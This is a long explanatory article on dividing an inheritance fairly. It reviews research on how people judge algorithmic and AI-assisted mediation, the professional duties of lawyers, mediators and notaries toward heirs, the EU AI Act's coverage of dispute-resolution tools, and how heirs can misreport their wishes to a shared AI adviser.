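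The advantage of discussion also depended on who was judging. People who said they tended to lead groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group than Spliddit did, but those with less influence rated the two about the same. One leader recalled being able to "get my pick of tasks". In a family, the sibling who usually gets her way may sincerely believe talking is the fairest method, while her quieter brother would do better with a program. However, the experiment doesn't show that quiet people got worse chores, and influence made no difference to how people rated their own assignments.

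Lee and Baykal expected people who knew how to program to think more highly of Spliddit, but found weak evidence of the opposite. The programmers may have expected more control over the result than they had.

This comparison can't show how much people minded that a computer had made the decision. Unlike Spliddit's users, the groups that talked also learned what everyone wanted, could volunteer for tasks and could revise the plan before settling on it.

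### Showing everyone the points

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 71 people in 23 groups used Spliddit to divide food and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they kept. Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, again after an explanation, and a third time after a chance to change it.

The explanation began with a step-by-step description of the algorithm's rules. Participants said that this alone didn't make them trust the result. They then saw a table of everyone's points, with the items each person had received highlighted. The table had a much larger effect, but it made the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others.

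The table helped when it corrected a false guess. One woman had received so many items that she wondered whether the other participant had given her everything because of her sex, but the table showed that he had wanted only certain things. When the table showed that some people had far fewer points than others, even participants who had received their first choice sometimes lowered their ratings, because they had assumed that everyone else had received theirs too.

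The same could happen to three heirs dividing a ring, a desk and a clock. Suppose each distributes 100 points among the items, and the program chooses the Nash solution. The numbers in bold show who gets what.

| | Ring | Desk | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | **25** | 15 |
| Ben | 50 | 30 | **20** |
| Clara | **70** | 20 | 10 |

Before seeing the table, Ben might think that all three had made similar sacrifices. The table shows him that he has 20 points and Clara has 70. Telling him that this division maximizes the product of their totals may only give him something more specific to object to. One participant in the experiment understood the rule but said he would rather have reduced the gap between the highest and lowest totals.

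The table also shifted blame from the algorithm to its users. Twelve people concluded that anyone unhappy with the result should blame the numbers participants had entered. This is sometimes true, but a widow who misunderstood what the points meant might then blame herself for a bad result when the designer of a confusing form was at fault.

### The power to change the result

In the last stage, each participant could move items on the screen and see how the totals changed. The group then discussed the result and could replace it. Only five of the 23 groups did so, but Lee and colleagues report that all the groups considered the allocation fair once they had been able to change it.

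Seventeen people said that trying alternatives showed them how limited the options were. Ben could learn the same thing from his table. If he takes the desk and Anna gets the clock, she has only 15 points. However the heirs divide these three objects, somebody ends up with 20 points or fewer. Ben may be more willing to believe this after trying the other divisions than after reading that the program found the best one.

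Talking also revealed people's reasons for wanting items, which the points did not show. When one participant said she wanted an item for her flight, another group member immediately thought she should have it. In an estate, a brother might want the desk because he works from home, or the clock because he used to wind it with his father. His siblings might respond differently to the two reasons even if he gave both objects 30 points.

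But the numbers made it harder for some people to be generous. In one group, a person with a single item wanted to give it to somebody who valued it more. A third participant pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The recipient became uncomfortable, and the group kept the allocation as it was. Others found it hard to say they were unhappy when the table showed they had received something they rated highly.

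Suppose Clara offers to swap her ring for Anna's desk because their mother once promised Anna the ring. Anna's total rises from 25 to 60 and Clara's falls from 70 to 20, so the family's combined total falls from 115 to 100. Displaying these totals would make Clara's gift look like a mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest showing rough sizes, such as larger and smaller circles, instead of exact numbers. A program for heirs could also hide the totals once someone said they wanted to make a gift.

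The experiment can't separate the effect of power from the effect of discussion, because participants received both in the same stage. It also had no comparison group, so ratings might have risen partly because people got used to the result. In a later study, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023), people thought a procedure fairer if they could contest its decision, which supports the idea that power matters. Explanations improved their opinion of the information they had received, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

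### The same decision from a human or a machine

Other researchers keep the decision the same and change only who participants are told made it. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, did this with four managerial decisions, some requiring mechanical skills and some human ones. People judged decisions about hiring and evaluating workers less fair when told that an algorithm had made them. *Ruled by robots* (2024) notes that people seem willing to leave analytical tasks to algorithms but reluctant to leave social ones to them. Dividing an estate involves both kinds of task, so heirs might accept a computed price for the car but still object when a program decides who should have their mother's ring.

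People may object partly because they doubt the software's accuracy. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, compared people's reactions to human and AI judges. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2025), reports that doubts about accuracy accounted for 29% of the drop in fairness ratings when the judge was an algorithm, while having less opportunity to tell one's side of the story accounted for only 2%. In workplace experiments, people also assumed that an algorithm had used less accurate information than a human who made the identical decision.

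The 2% is surprising, given how much Spliddit's users valued discussion. But people judging an imaginary court case may be less bothered by having no chance to speak than an heir would be if a program's calculation left out her years of caring for a parent. In her case, accuracy and being heard are also hard to separate, because the program can't account for the care unless someone enters it.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested different combinations of human and machine decision-making in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People thought decisions fairest when a human was heavily involved and used a machine's prediction, and least fair when the machine decided alone. A human who weighs a prediction and decides does more than one who only supervises, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that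 human oversight made no difference. If the same is true of inheritance, families may receive a program's proposal better when a mediator discusses it with them than when a lawyer checks it privately.

Knowing the source can also change how people respond to legal advice. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe experiments in which people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When people knew which advice came from a lawyer, they relied on the lawyer more. A company could therefore get more heirs to sign by hiding that software wrote the proposal, even though the heirs might want to know.

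Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy hold that people's preference for humans or AI depends partly on control over the outcome, and they cite a 2018 study by Sela in support. *Can computers be fair?* compared online mediation, in which disputants can reject a proposal, with online arbitration, in which the decision binds them. Either software or a human was in charge, and the study measured how fair the procedure seemed to the disputants. If most heirs accepted proposals from software they could ignore, that would be weak evidence that they would accept the same software as a judge.

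### A robot in the middle

An experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark varied the mediator while keeping the method the same. Participants negotiated in pairs on behalf of two owners who were splitting up a company. Both owners wanted the most important asset, a patent, which, like a family home, could not be divided. They could also sell the patent to an investor, but each negotiator had only part of the information needed to discover this.

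After a first round of talks, some pairs received advice from a program on a screen. Others received the same kind of advice from a human mediator or from a small robot that a hidden person operated and spoke through. A control group took a break instead.

Pairs with the robot reached agreement more often than pairs with the human mediator, and were more satisfied with their results. Pairs with the screen reached about as many agreements as those with the human mediator. Participants rated the robot, the screen and the human mediator about equally for helping them reach a fair agreement.

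The result is weak evidence about AI because a person was speaking through the robot. The researchers think the robot's novelty may have encouraged creative solutions. In an earlier experiment with a similar program, pairs who used it together on one computer agreed more often than pairs with a human mediator, but pairs with the human found their mediator more helpful.

The incentives in Aarhus were also weak. Participants represented other people and were paid for their time in the laboratory, not for what they won, whereas heirs who give up a house bear the loss themselves.

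### Language models as mediators

A language model can ask people what they want and respond to their reasons, which Spliddit's sliders couldn't do. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues tested how well language models could choose a mediator's next step in written disputes and draft the message. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that evaluators rated the model's choice of step at least as good as a human's in 62% of cases, and its message at least as good in 84%.

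These figures include ties, so the 62% doesn't show that the model usually chose better. In the other 38% of cases, the evaluators preferred the human's choice. The evaluators were neither expert mediators nor parties to the disputes. A message that an outsider finds warm and balanced may infuriate a brother who thinks his sister has hidden their mother's savings. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably write better messages, but only a test with people in a dispute can show whether those people would accept them.

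In a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, a language model wrote statements of common ground for groups divided on contentious issues, according to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy. Group members preferred these to statements by trained humans, and their views moved closer together. Siblings could use a similar tool to establish, for example, that they all want the house to stay in the family if whoever keeps it pays a fair price. But they would still have to agree on the price, and giving up a house is much harder than endorsing a statement.

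Park (2025), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, studied court-connected mediation, a setting closer to an inheritance case. In a web experiment with 1,000 people, Park tested reactions to a chatbot mediator and to a settlement proposal written by AI. People were skeptical at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. Surveys asking whether people would trust an AI mediator may therefore overstate how much heirs would resist one in practice.

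Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that people judge an algorithm to be fairer when it decides in their favor. If a program gives a sister the house and her brother a payment he considers too small, the difference in their ratings may reflect their shares more than the procedure. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking both to rate the procedure before showing them the proposal.

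### What makes a procedure seem legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is how much people regard a procedure and its result as fair and binding on them. Lee and colleagues draw on research about courts, workplaces and other institutions to list the elements that make a procedure seem fair. An heir might ask about any of them.

The rules should be clear, people should consider them valid, the decision should reflect the concerns of everyone involved, and someone should explain the result. People won't necessarily consider a rule valid just because it is clear. The nurse who moved in with her mother, for example, could understand every step of a program that divides the estate into thirds and still reject that division.

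Two more elements are process control, which is influence over what evidence counts and how people present it, and outcome control, which is the power to appeal against a result or change it. The nurse has process control if she can submit a record of the care she provided, and outcome control if she can refuse the proposal. She can have one without the other. Spliddit lets heirs supply the numbers and refuse the result, but it gives them no way to claim that one of them deserves more.

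Throughout the process, people also want the decision-maker to be consistent, competent and benevolent, and they want a chance to speak. Software can be more consistent because it can apply the same rule to the eldest child and the youngest, but it is harder for software to show benevolence. In research that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, people saw a human judge as more empathetic than an AI judge. Those who thought a judge was empathetic also tended to trust the judge more and accept the judgment.

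Lee and colleagues note that people think a result is fairer if they can express an opinion about it, even after the decision is final. A company that wants quick settlements might be tempted to exploit this. Its program could invite each heir to write about what the house means to them, then propose the same split it would have proposed anyway. The heirs might feel better about the result without getting any more of what they want. A program should tell heirs before they start writing whether their words can affect the division.

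Designers face a similar temptation with explanations. The table of points upset some people who had received less, so a designer could raise satisfaction by showing it only to those who had done well. Lee and colleagues point out this danger. A tool designed only to get high fairness ratings could hide the information an heir needs to object.

### After everyone has signed

These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether people keep to a split over time. Participants took home the snacks they divided and finished the chores they divided within the session. Some parts of an estate can be settled as quickly, such as handing over a clock, but a brother who buys out his sisters' shares of a house in installments may have to keep paying for ten years. He may be satisfied with the split when he signs and resent it a few years later if the roof leaks or house prices fall.

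A fair procedure may help people accept a split. Lee and colleagues cite research linking procedural fairness to better compliance with negotiated agreements, and Chen and colleagues discuss a similar link for court decisions. That research doesn't establish how heirs would respond to a split proposed by software. People may also keep to an unfair agreement because a lawsuit would cost too much, so compliance doesn't prove that the division was fair.

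*Factors in Fairness and Emotion in Online Case Resolution Systems* (2017) surveyed 209 litigants who had recently used an online system to resolve a court case. They were more likely to call the process fair if the system was easy to use, if they did well in the case and if they thought the procedure was just. The survey doesn't show which of these caused which, and people who won may have remembered the website more favorably because they won.

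A University of Haifa project plans to collect more evidence of this kind through laboratory experiments, interviews and real data from France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The project separates three questions: whether people have access to a procedure, how fair they think the procedure is, and whether its outcomes are just. This matters for heirs because a widow who doesn't know that the law gives her half the estate may be content with a third. The university's Dispute Resolution Automation Lab also lists a March 2026 talk on a large-scale analysis of how human facilitators behave in divorce negotiations.

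### From a chocolate bar to a family home

Laboratory experiments are better at exposing problems than at showing that a system is ready for families. If people struggle to express their preferences in numbers when the prize is a chocolate bar, heirs are unlikely to find it easier soon after a funeral. If unequal totals bother people sharing potato chips, they will probably bother siblings sharing a house. Success under these easy conditions is less informative, because the system may still fail when people have more to lose.

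The comparison between Spliddit and discussion is particularly hard to apply to families. Most of the participants in Lee and Baykal's first experiment didn't know each other, and the second also used groups of strangers. They had no old grievances and no spouses urging them to hold out. The result gives siblings who can still talk calmly a good reason to do so before entering any numbers. But many heirs would turn to software only after talking had failed. Their alternative may be to hire two lawyers and wait a year, and neither experiment compared the software with that.

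Generosity also means something different when the stakes are high. Giving a stranger a $5 chocolate bar is a small kindness, but a sister who gives up a third of a $925,000 house loses about $308,000, and she might do it out of love, guilt or fear of her brother. The experiments show that people sometimes want to give way and that a rigid program can make this harder, but they can't show how often an heir who gives way will regret it.

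The experiments also had few groups. Members of a group influence one another, so Lee and Baykal's 103 participants provide closer to 33 independent observations. That was enough to detect a large difference between discussion and Spliddit, but it wouldn't be enough to work out whether stepchildren, absent siblings or heirs with little money react differently.

A more direct test would give families with actual estates to divide the same proposal, randomly assigned to come from either a human mediator or a program. Within each group, some families could revise the proposal together, while others could only accept or refuse it. The researchers would ask heirs about the procedure before anyone saw their share, ask how satisfied they were afterward, and record who signed. They would also need to follow up a few years later to find out whether heirs who had agreed to pay their siblings were still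 doing so.

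## Whom a mediator, an estate lawyer or an AI tool acts for

Heirs who receive a proposal will want to know whether the person or program that prepared it is working for one of the other heirs. Lawyers, mediators and notaries have professional rules about whom they act for. Their roles differ most clearly in what each may do with something an heir says in private.

Suppose Marc, Elena and Julia inherit their mother's $480,000 house in equal shares. Marc, who is also the executor, lives there and wants to keep it, so he has to pay each sister $160,000. Julia is worn out by months of arguing and tells someone in confidence that she would take $130,000. If Marc finds out, he can probably keep the house for $30,000 less. Elena might think that half of whatever Julia gives up should go to her.

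### The executor and the executor's lawyer

If Julia tells Marc directly, he is in an awkward position. A buyer may accept a low price, but an executor is a fiduciary, who must manage property for the benefit of others. *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 3-703* holds executors to the same standard of care as trustees and requires them to distribute the estate as the will directs, as quickly as the estate's best interests allow. Montana Code Annotated's *72-3-610. General duties* (2013) requires executors to use their powers in the best interests of the people who inherit.

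Julia is free to give away part of her share. But Marc should first make sure she knows what her share is worth and tell her anything he has learned about its value as executor. If he has an appraisal of $510,000 that he has not shown her, she is giving up $40,000 instead of $30,000, and a court might well set the agreement aside.

Marc's sisters may think the lawyer he hires to help with the estate is the family's lawyer. According to a D.C. Bar opinion, the client in the District of Columbia and most other jurisdictions is the fiduciary, not the estate. The bar wrote the opinion in response to a lawyer who worked for a conservator, someone who manages the property of a person unable to do so. She believed that the conservator was harming the estate and that she could oppose the conservator because the estate was her client, but the bar told her that her client was the conservator.

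The sisters' position is the same even though Marc is an heir as well as the executor. The Oregon State Bar considered a widow who had both roles and concluded that her lawyer had one client with several interests, so the rules on conflicts between clients did not apply. The lawyer still could not help her do anything illegal or fraudulent.

Not everyone agrees on who an estate lawyer's client is. Gifford, in *Office of Bar Counsel*, describes a second approach, in which the lawyer represents only the estate, not the executor or the heirs, much as a company's lawyer represents the company. On a third view, the client is the estate including its beneficiaries. ISBA's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, from Illinois, finds no single definition.

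Suppose Julia phones the estate's lawyer and mentions the $130,000. On the majority view, Marc is the lawyer's client, and the lawyer will normally have to tell him, because the figure is useful to him and lawyers must keep their clients informed. If the estate is the client, it is hard to know what the lawyer should do, since the estate is worth the same whoever gets the $30,000. Gifford advises lawyers to explain their role at the outset, which helps Julia only if they do so before she mentions a figure.

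Her own lawyer may use the figure only for her benefit. He could ask for the full $160,000 and understate her willingness to compromise, which American ethics rules allow when a lawyer is negotiating for a client.

### One lawyer for all three

Siblings may prefer to share a lawyer because it costs less than hiring one each. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt for their own lawyers. Under its *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer has a conflict if two clients are directly opposed, or if there is a significant risk that duties to one will limit what the lawyer can do for another.

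A lawyer can sometimes represent several heirs despite a conflict of interest. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a state version with official comments, sets the conditions. The lawyer must reasonably believe that he can represent each client competently, no law may forbid it, and the clients must not be suing one another in the same case. Each client must consent in writing after hearing the risks. The comments give dividing an estate's property as an example of work that one lawyer might do for several people.

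Sharing one lawyer suits siblings who broadly agree and need someone to work out the details. A lawyer cannot represent them all if they are about to sue one another or negotiate bitterly, and according to the comments, this is unlikely to work for clients who are already hostile. After months of arguing, it may be too late for Marc and his sisters to share a lawyer.

Julia's remark would probably end the arrangement. Each client has a right to know anything that might affect their interests, and to expect the lawyer to use it for their benefit. Marc would benefit from paying $130,000, and Julia from receiving $160,000. If she asks the lawyer not to tell the others, he will almost certainly have to withdraw, ordinarily from representing all three. If the siblings then sue one another, the privilege that usually keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court won't cover what she told him.

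Clients who share a lawyer can agree in advance that the lawyer will keep certain facts about one client from the others. The comments give the example of a trade secret that doesn't affect the clients' joint venture. Julia's lowest price is hardly comparable, because it is exactly what Marc would want to know.

### The mediator who has talked to Julia

A mediator represents none of the heirs. Under Rule 2.4, which the Kansas Courts publish, a lawyer acting as a mediator or other neutral must tell people without lawyers that he does not represent them. If they don't seem to understand, he must explain how his role differs from that of a lawyer with a client.

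The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, apply to all mediators, many of whom aren't lawyers. The standards don't have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them. Mediators must be impartial, meaning free from favoritism, bias or prejudice. They must also respect self-determination, meaning each person makes a free and informed choice about the process and the result. A mediator who meets someone privately may not pass on what they said, directly or indirectly, without that person's consent.

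A mediator can easily pass on information indirectly. Suppose Marc has offered $115,000. A mediator who knows Julia's figure could press him until he reaches $130,000 and then stop. Marc may guess why the pressure ended. Even if he doesn't, he has saved $30,000 because the mediator knew her figure. The standards forbid mediators to undermine anyone's free choice to raise settlement rates, but Julia would have trouble proving that the mediator had done so.

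Marc may also ask whether Julia would take less than $160,000. The mediator can't say yes, because Julia told her that in confidence, and can't say no, because that would be false. The American Bar Association (ABA) ethics committee considered a similar problem in Formal Opinion 518, *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025). Under the opinion, a lawyer who is mediating may not say "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" if he knows that it isn't. Julia's own lawyer could probably say this, because people expect advocates to exaggerate but are more likely to believe a neutral mediator. JAMS, which promotes private mediation, notes that this is the first ABA opinion to apply the conduct rules directly to lawyers who mediate, and that it is persuasive but not binding.

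The mediator can decline to say whether an heir will compromise, but he has to do so consistently. If he tells Marc that Elena won't compromise and then refuses to discuss Julia, Marc will conclude that Julia would. It is safer to announce at the start that he never answers questions about anyone's limits.

Julia can also give permission on her own terms. She might let the mediator say that she would accept less if Marc paid within 30 days, or ask the mediator to present $140,000 as his own idea so that she doesn't look weak. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, calls this a common technique, which training programs recommend because people tend to undervalue ideas from the other side. Waldman thinks the mediator could still say that the idea emerged in discussion. But if Marc asks whether it was Julia's, the mediator now has to consider whether an evasive reply amounts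 to a lie.

The mediator also cannot freely change roles afterward. *Lawyers and Third-Party Neutrals* (Fisher, 2025) covers the rules for lawyers who serve as neutrals. One such rule, Rule 1.12, prevents a lawyer who mediated a dispute from later representing one side in it unless all the parties consent in writing. The Model Standards also require consent before a mediator takes on a second role in the same dispute, such as arbitrator. Without that requirement, the person deciding Julia's share might already know how little she would accept.

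### A notary who advises everyone

In much of continental Europe, families take an estate to a notary, a trained lawyer who holds a public office, unlike an American notary public, who mainly witnesses signatures. Under Germany's Federal Notaries' Code, a notary represents no party and gives independent, impartial advice to everyone involved. The country's Notarization Act requires the notary to find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and make sure that inexperienced people aren't disadvantaged. Heirs who agree that one of them will take over a house need a notary to record the agreement.

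A German notary therefore gives legal advice to all the heirs, whereas an American mediator shouldn't give it to any of them. If Julia mentions her lower figure to a notary, the notary would breach impartiality by tipping off Marc. But the notary should tell her plainly that she is entitled to a third and would be giving up $30,000. If she still wants to settle for less and Marc agrees, the notary can record their agreement.

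Under Belgian law, a notary who notices that the parties' interests conflict, or that an agreement is lopsided, must point this out and tell the parties that each may choose their own notary or adviser.

Even a conscientious notary can't replace an advocate. If Julia had a caregiver's claim to a larger share, a German notary could explain it to all three heirs, but would not argue that her work was worth €60,000 when Marc said it was worth €10,000.

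### Should a neutral suggest a figure?

American mediators have long disagreed about whether to give opinions. Waldman recounts that in 1999 North Carolina's courts let mediators ask whether a proposal was feasible but not give their opinion of it. In 2000, Virginia's guidance let mediators there hand out statutes and brochures but not predict how the law would apply to the dispute.

Many rules have since become looser. North Carolina now lets mediators give an opinion as a last resort, if asked. In California, a mediator may explain how the law applies but not what position a party should take. Florida's mediators may discuss the merits of a claim but not how the assigned judge would decide it. Under Opinion 518, a mediator may predict how a court is likely to rule but may not tell a party that a settlement is in their best interest.

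Waldman doubts that this distinction achieves much. In her example, a mediator may say that a court would probably award between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that accepting $400,000 is in the party's best interest. Most listeners would work that out for themselves. She also objects to the idea that a mediator should help people settle regardless of their interests, because she thinks the purpose of mediation is to leave both sides better off.

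An heir who can't afford a lawyer may have no way to learn that an offer is poor unless the mediator gives an opinion, and Waldman notes that clients want this kind of help. But people who trust a mediator may treat a prediction as an instruction, and they are less likely to question a mistaken prediction from a mediator than from the other side's lawyer.

Proposing a figure is riskier than predicting what a court would do. If the mediator knows that Julia would take $130,000 and Marc could pay $160,000, any figure in between will probably settle their dispute, and the mediator's choice decides how they split the $30,000 difference. Both would accept $130,000, which gives Marc the whole difference, and the mediator could still count the case as a success.

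One safeguard is for the mediator to propose only figures they could justify with all three heirs in the room. For example, the mediator could suggest $152,000, each heir's third of the proceeds if they sold the house and paid 5% in selling costs. That figure doesn't rely on anything said in private, and Julia could still choose to take less.

The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) assume that some mediators will make proposals. The mediator must tell the parties that they may refuse any proposal, including the mediator's own, and must never pressure them to settle.

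### Is neutrality fair to the weaker heir?

Marc has the house and the paperwork, and he can wait. Suppose Julia is renting and needs money soon. A mediator who treats them identically leaves Marc's advantages in place, and a critic of neutrality would say this helps Marc. If nobody tells Julia that $130,000 is well below her share, she can't make an informed choice. The usual advice is to see a lawyer, but Waldman points out that Opinion 518 doesn't address what a mediator should do when someone can't afford one.

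A defender of neutrality would reply that a mediator has to judge which heir is weaker, perhaps after knowing the family for only an hour. Julia may be richer than Marc and may want him to have the money because he looked after their mother. If the mediator encourages her to hold out, Marc may walk away, leaving her with the lawsuit she was trying to avoid. Self-determination also includes the freedom to accept less, whether out of generosity or to avoid conflict.

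Professional standards mainly call for the mediator to adjust the process. Under the 2005 standards, the mediator should look for changes that would help anyone who has difficulty understanding or taking part. The 2025 family standards, which cover divorce and family cases but don't specifically address estates, are more demanding. The mediator must meet each party separately and ask about obstacles such as abuse, financial pressure or poor literacy. If only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the imbalance and may pause or end the session.

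The family standards also list reasons to stop a mediation, including when a party withholds information that the others need or when the mediator reasonably believes an agreement is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Julia's $130,000 is unlikely to count as unconscionable, but $20,000 for the same share might.

Sometimes the mediator can reduce the pressure without taking sides. If Julia urgently needs $20,000 for a deposit on a flat, Marc might be able to pay her that much early from the estate's cash, after setting aside enough for its debts. She could then negotiate over the rest without rushing. Marc would still receive his full inheritance, though he would lose some bargaining power.

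In inheritance disputes, unlike many others, the will or the law has often already fixed each person's share. A mediator can therefore tell all three heirs that each is due a third of $480,000 without favoring anyone, which would do much to protect Julia. The mediator has a stronger reason to stay silent when the shares themselves are in dispute.

### Who chooses the software, and who reads what Julia types?

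Software holds no professional license, so the rules for lawyers and mediators affect it only through the people who use it. CORDIS describes existing theories and rules of dispute resolution as still focused on human third parties. The reasoning behind the professional rules can still help heirs decide whether to trust a program.

A lawyer may accept payment from someone other than the client if the client knows and agrees and the payment doesn't compromise the lawyer's loyalty. A mediator may accept unequal payments from the parties but shouldn't agree to a fee that depends on whether they settle or for how much. A software company that charges heirs only when they sign an agreement has the incentive this rule is meant to prevent. It earns nothing while Julia holds out, so it gains if its program nudges her toward $130,000.

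If Marc, as executor, chooses the program and pays for it from the estate, his sisters bear two thirds of the cost. They can reasonably ask to approve the choice and see the instructions he gives it. If he pays for it himself and uses it as a private adviser, they have no such grounds to ask, but he shouldn't present its proposals as neutral.

The heirs also need to know who can read what they enter. If Julia types her figure into an account that Marc controls, he may see it. Separate accounts would prevent this, but a program that stores her figure could still reveal it indirectly by suggesting that Marc offer $135,000. A lawyer who had mediated the dispute could not become Marc's lawyer without Julia's consent, but Marc could ask the same chat program for private advice the next morning. Whether it still had access to her conversation would depend on how the company designed it.

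Software can use private limits fairly if everyone knows the rule beforehand. In blind bidding, Marc enters the most he would pay and Julia enters the least she would accept. If his figure is at least as high as hers, the program sets the price at the midpoint. If he enters $160,000 and she enters $130,000, she gets $145,000. Knowing the rule, she might enter $145,000 instead and get $152,500, but there would be no agreement if Marc's limit was below $145,000. She would at least know that she was bargaining, which a person confiding in a friendly chatbot may not realize.

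Hyder-Rahman, Alofs and Giacalone (2025), in *Digital Justice through AI in Family (Patrimonial) Law, and Beyond*, introduce research connected with the CREA projects and stress the need for human oversight. Oversight protects Julia only if the person overseeing the program has a duty to her. Marc's lawyer could supervise it carefully and still use her figure for his client, which a mediator or notary could not do.

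### Who is liable for a mistake?

Suppose the program wrongly calculates Julia's share as a quarter, and she signs for $120,000. If Marc, as executor, relied on the program, she can hold him to a trustee's standard of care, and blaming the software will probably not excuse him. A lawyer who passed on the figure without checking it would probably be held responsible too.

If the heirs used the program by themselves, Julia may have a claim only against the company, and its terms of use may limit that claim. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss like hers. She would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

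### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including keeping technical documentation and logs, managing risks and allowing for human oversight. *Final Report and Guidelines of IDEA project* (Lupo, Sbarro and colleagues, 2025) notes that this category includes AI for courts, and discusses dangers such as bias, opaque reasoning and automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

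The Act's list covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation and arbitration. The preamble explains that this means use by dispute resolution bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. On that reading, these are the likely results for tools that heirs might use:

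| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrator's program applies inheritance law to the family's facts | Yes | It helps produce a binding decision |
| A mediation body's program assesses each heir's legal claim and proposes a settlement | Probably | The signed agreement has legal effects |
| A program divides furniture according to the heirs' points | Probably not | It doesn't interpret facts or law |
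| A program translates messages between heirs | Probably not | The task is ancillary |
| Julia asks a general chatbot about her share | Probably not | No court or dispute resolution body is using it |

The classification depends on who uses a system and for what purpose, so the same language model could appear in several rows. Julia could lose as much money by following bad advice from a general chatbot as from a mediation body's program, but the extra duties would probably not apply to the chatbot.

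Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as dispute resolution, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A family that starts dividing an estate now may well finish before they apply.

### Guidance for mediators and arbitrators who use AI

The 2025 family standards for mediators define technology to include AI, language models and algorithmic decision-making tools. Before using any of these, a mediator should explain the benefits, drawbacks and alternatives and get informed consent from all the parties. If one party doesn't want a language model to draft the proposals, the mediator should offer another way of working.

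Mediators should also evaluate their tools regularly and protect the data they enter as carefully as anything else they hear in mediation. Pasting Julia's remark into a public chatbot would share it with a company she never agreed to confide in. These standards use "should" for the consent requirement, which means a mediator needs a very strong reason to depart from it, and "shall" for confidentiality, which leaves no such discretion.

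Several mediation organizations and two sections of the American Bar Association (ABA) support the standards. The ABA's policymaking House of Delegates was due to consider them in February 2026, but the ABA's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) lists no action on them. At that meeting, the House adopted a revised model rule on clients with decision-making limitations, which could affect how a lawyer represents an heir with dementia.

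Arbitrators, unlike mediators, impose decisions. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) advises them not to give up their decision-making powers to AI and encourages them to consult the parties about using it. Like the family mediation standards, this guidance is addressed to professionals, so if Marc and his sisters use a chatbot without a mediator or arbitrator, nobody in the conversation has a professional duty to follow it.

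## One AI adviser for the whole family, or one for each heir

If Marc, Elena and Julia use a chatbot without a professional, they could describe the estate together in one conversation and ask for a fair proposal. Or each could have a private AI adviser, perhaps one that bargains with the others' advisers. Researchers have tested versions of both arrangements, though with simulated robots, invented goods and office workers' old belongings instead of estates.

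### When it pays to exaggerate

An assistance game is a computer science model in which a machine helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. The machine learns this from the person's behavior. Since both are working toward the same goal, the person has no reason to mislead it.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a machine that helps several people with different wishes. The machine tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so someone may now get a better result by misleading the machine.

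Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara inherit a cottage and let a shared adviser decide how many weeks a year to rent it out. Each drafts a calendar, and the adviser averages the number of rental weeks. Anna wants 12 weeks, Ben 15 and Clara 18, so if all three answer honestly, the result is 15. If Anna instead asks for three, the average falls to the 12 she wanted. In a group of N people, someone who knows the others' requests can get a result of x by asking for N times x minus the sum of those requests, which for Anna is 36 − 33 = 3.

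In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) derive this rule for a widely used family of learning methods, which adjust a machine's behavior until it matches the average of what people have shown it. They also prove that a computer can quickly work out the best way to mislead the machine, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation.

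If all three siblings exaggerate as much as they can, Anna and Ben ask for no weeks, Clara asks for all 52, and the average is 17.3. Anna and Ben would have done better if everyone had been honest. Clara does better than before, but only because she has more room to exaggerate upward within the 52-week year than they have to exaggerate downward.

Whether an heir gains by lying depends partly on what the other heirs want. In a simulation by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, a person did best by behaving honestly when the other person liked something she also liked, but not when the other person wanted something she didn't care about. The simulated decision affected everyone, as renting out the cottage would. When only one heir can have an object, shared tastes make the problem worse, because two sisters who both want the piano each have a reason to exaggerate how much they want it.

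A better formula than the average wouldn't solve the problem in general. A procedure is called straightforward if each person has a best strategy whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that when people may have any preferences, the only straightforward procedures allow just two outcomes, let one person choose, or use chance to pick between procedures of these kinds. The siblings could vote on whether to keep or sell the cottage, or draw a name from a hat and let that person decide, but few families would want an adviser limited to such procedures.

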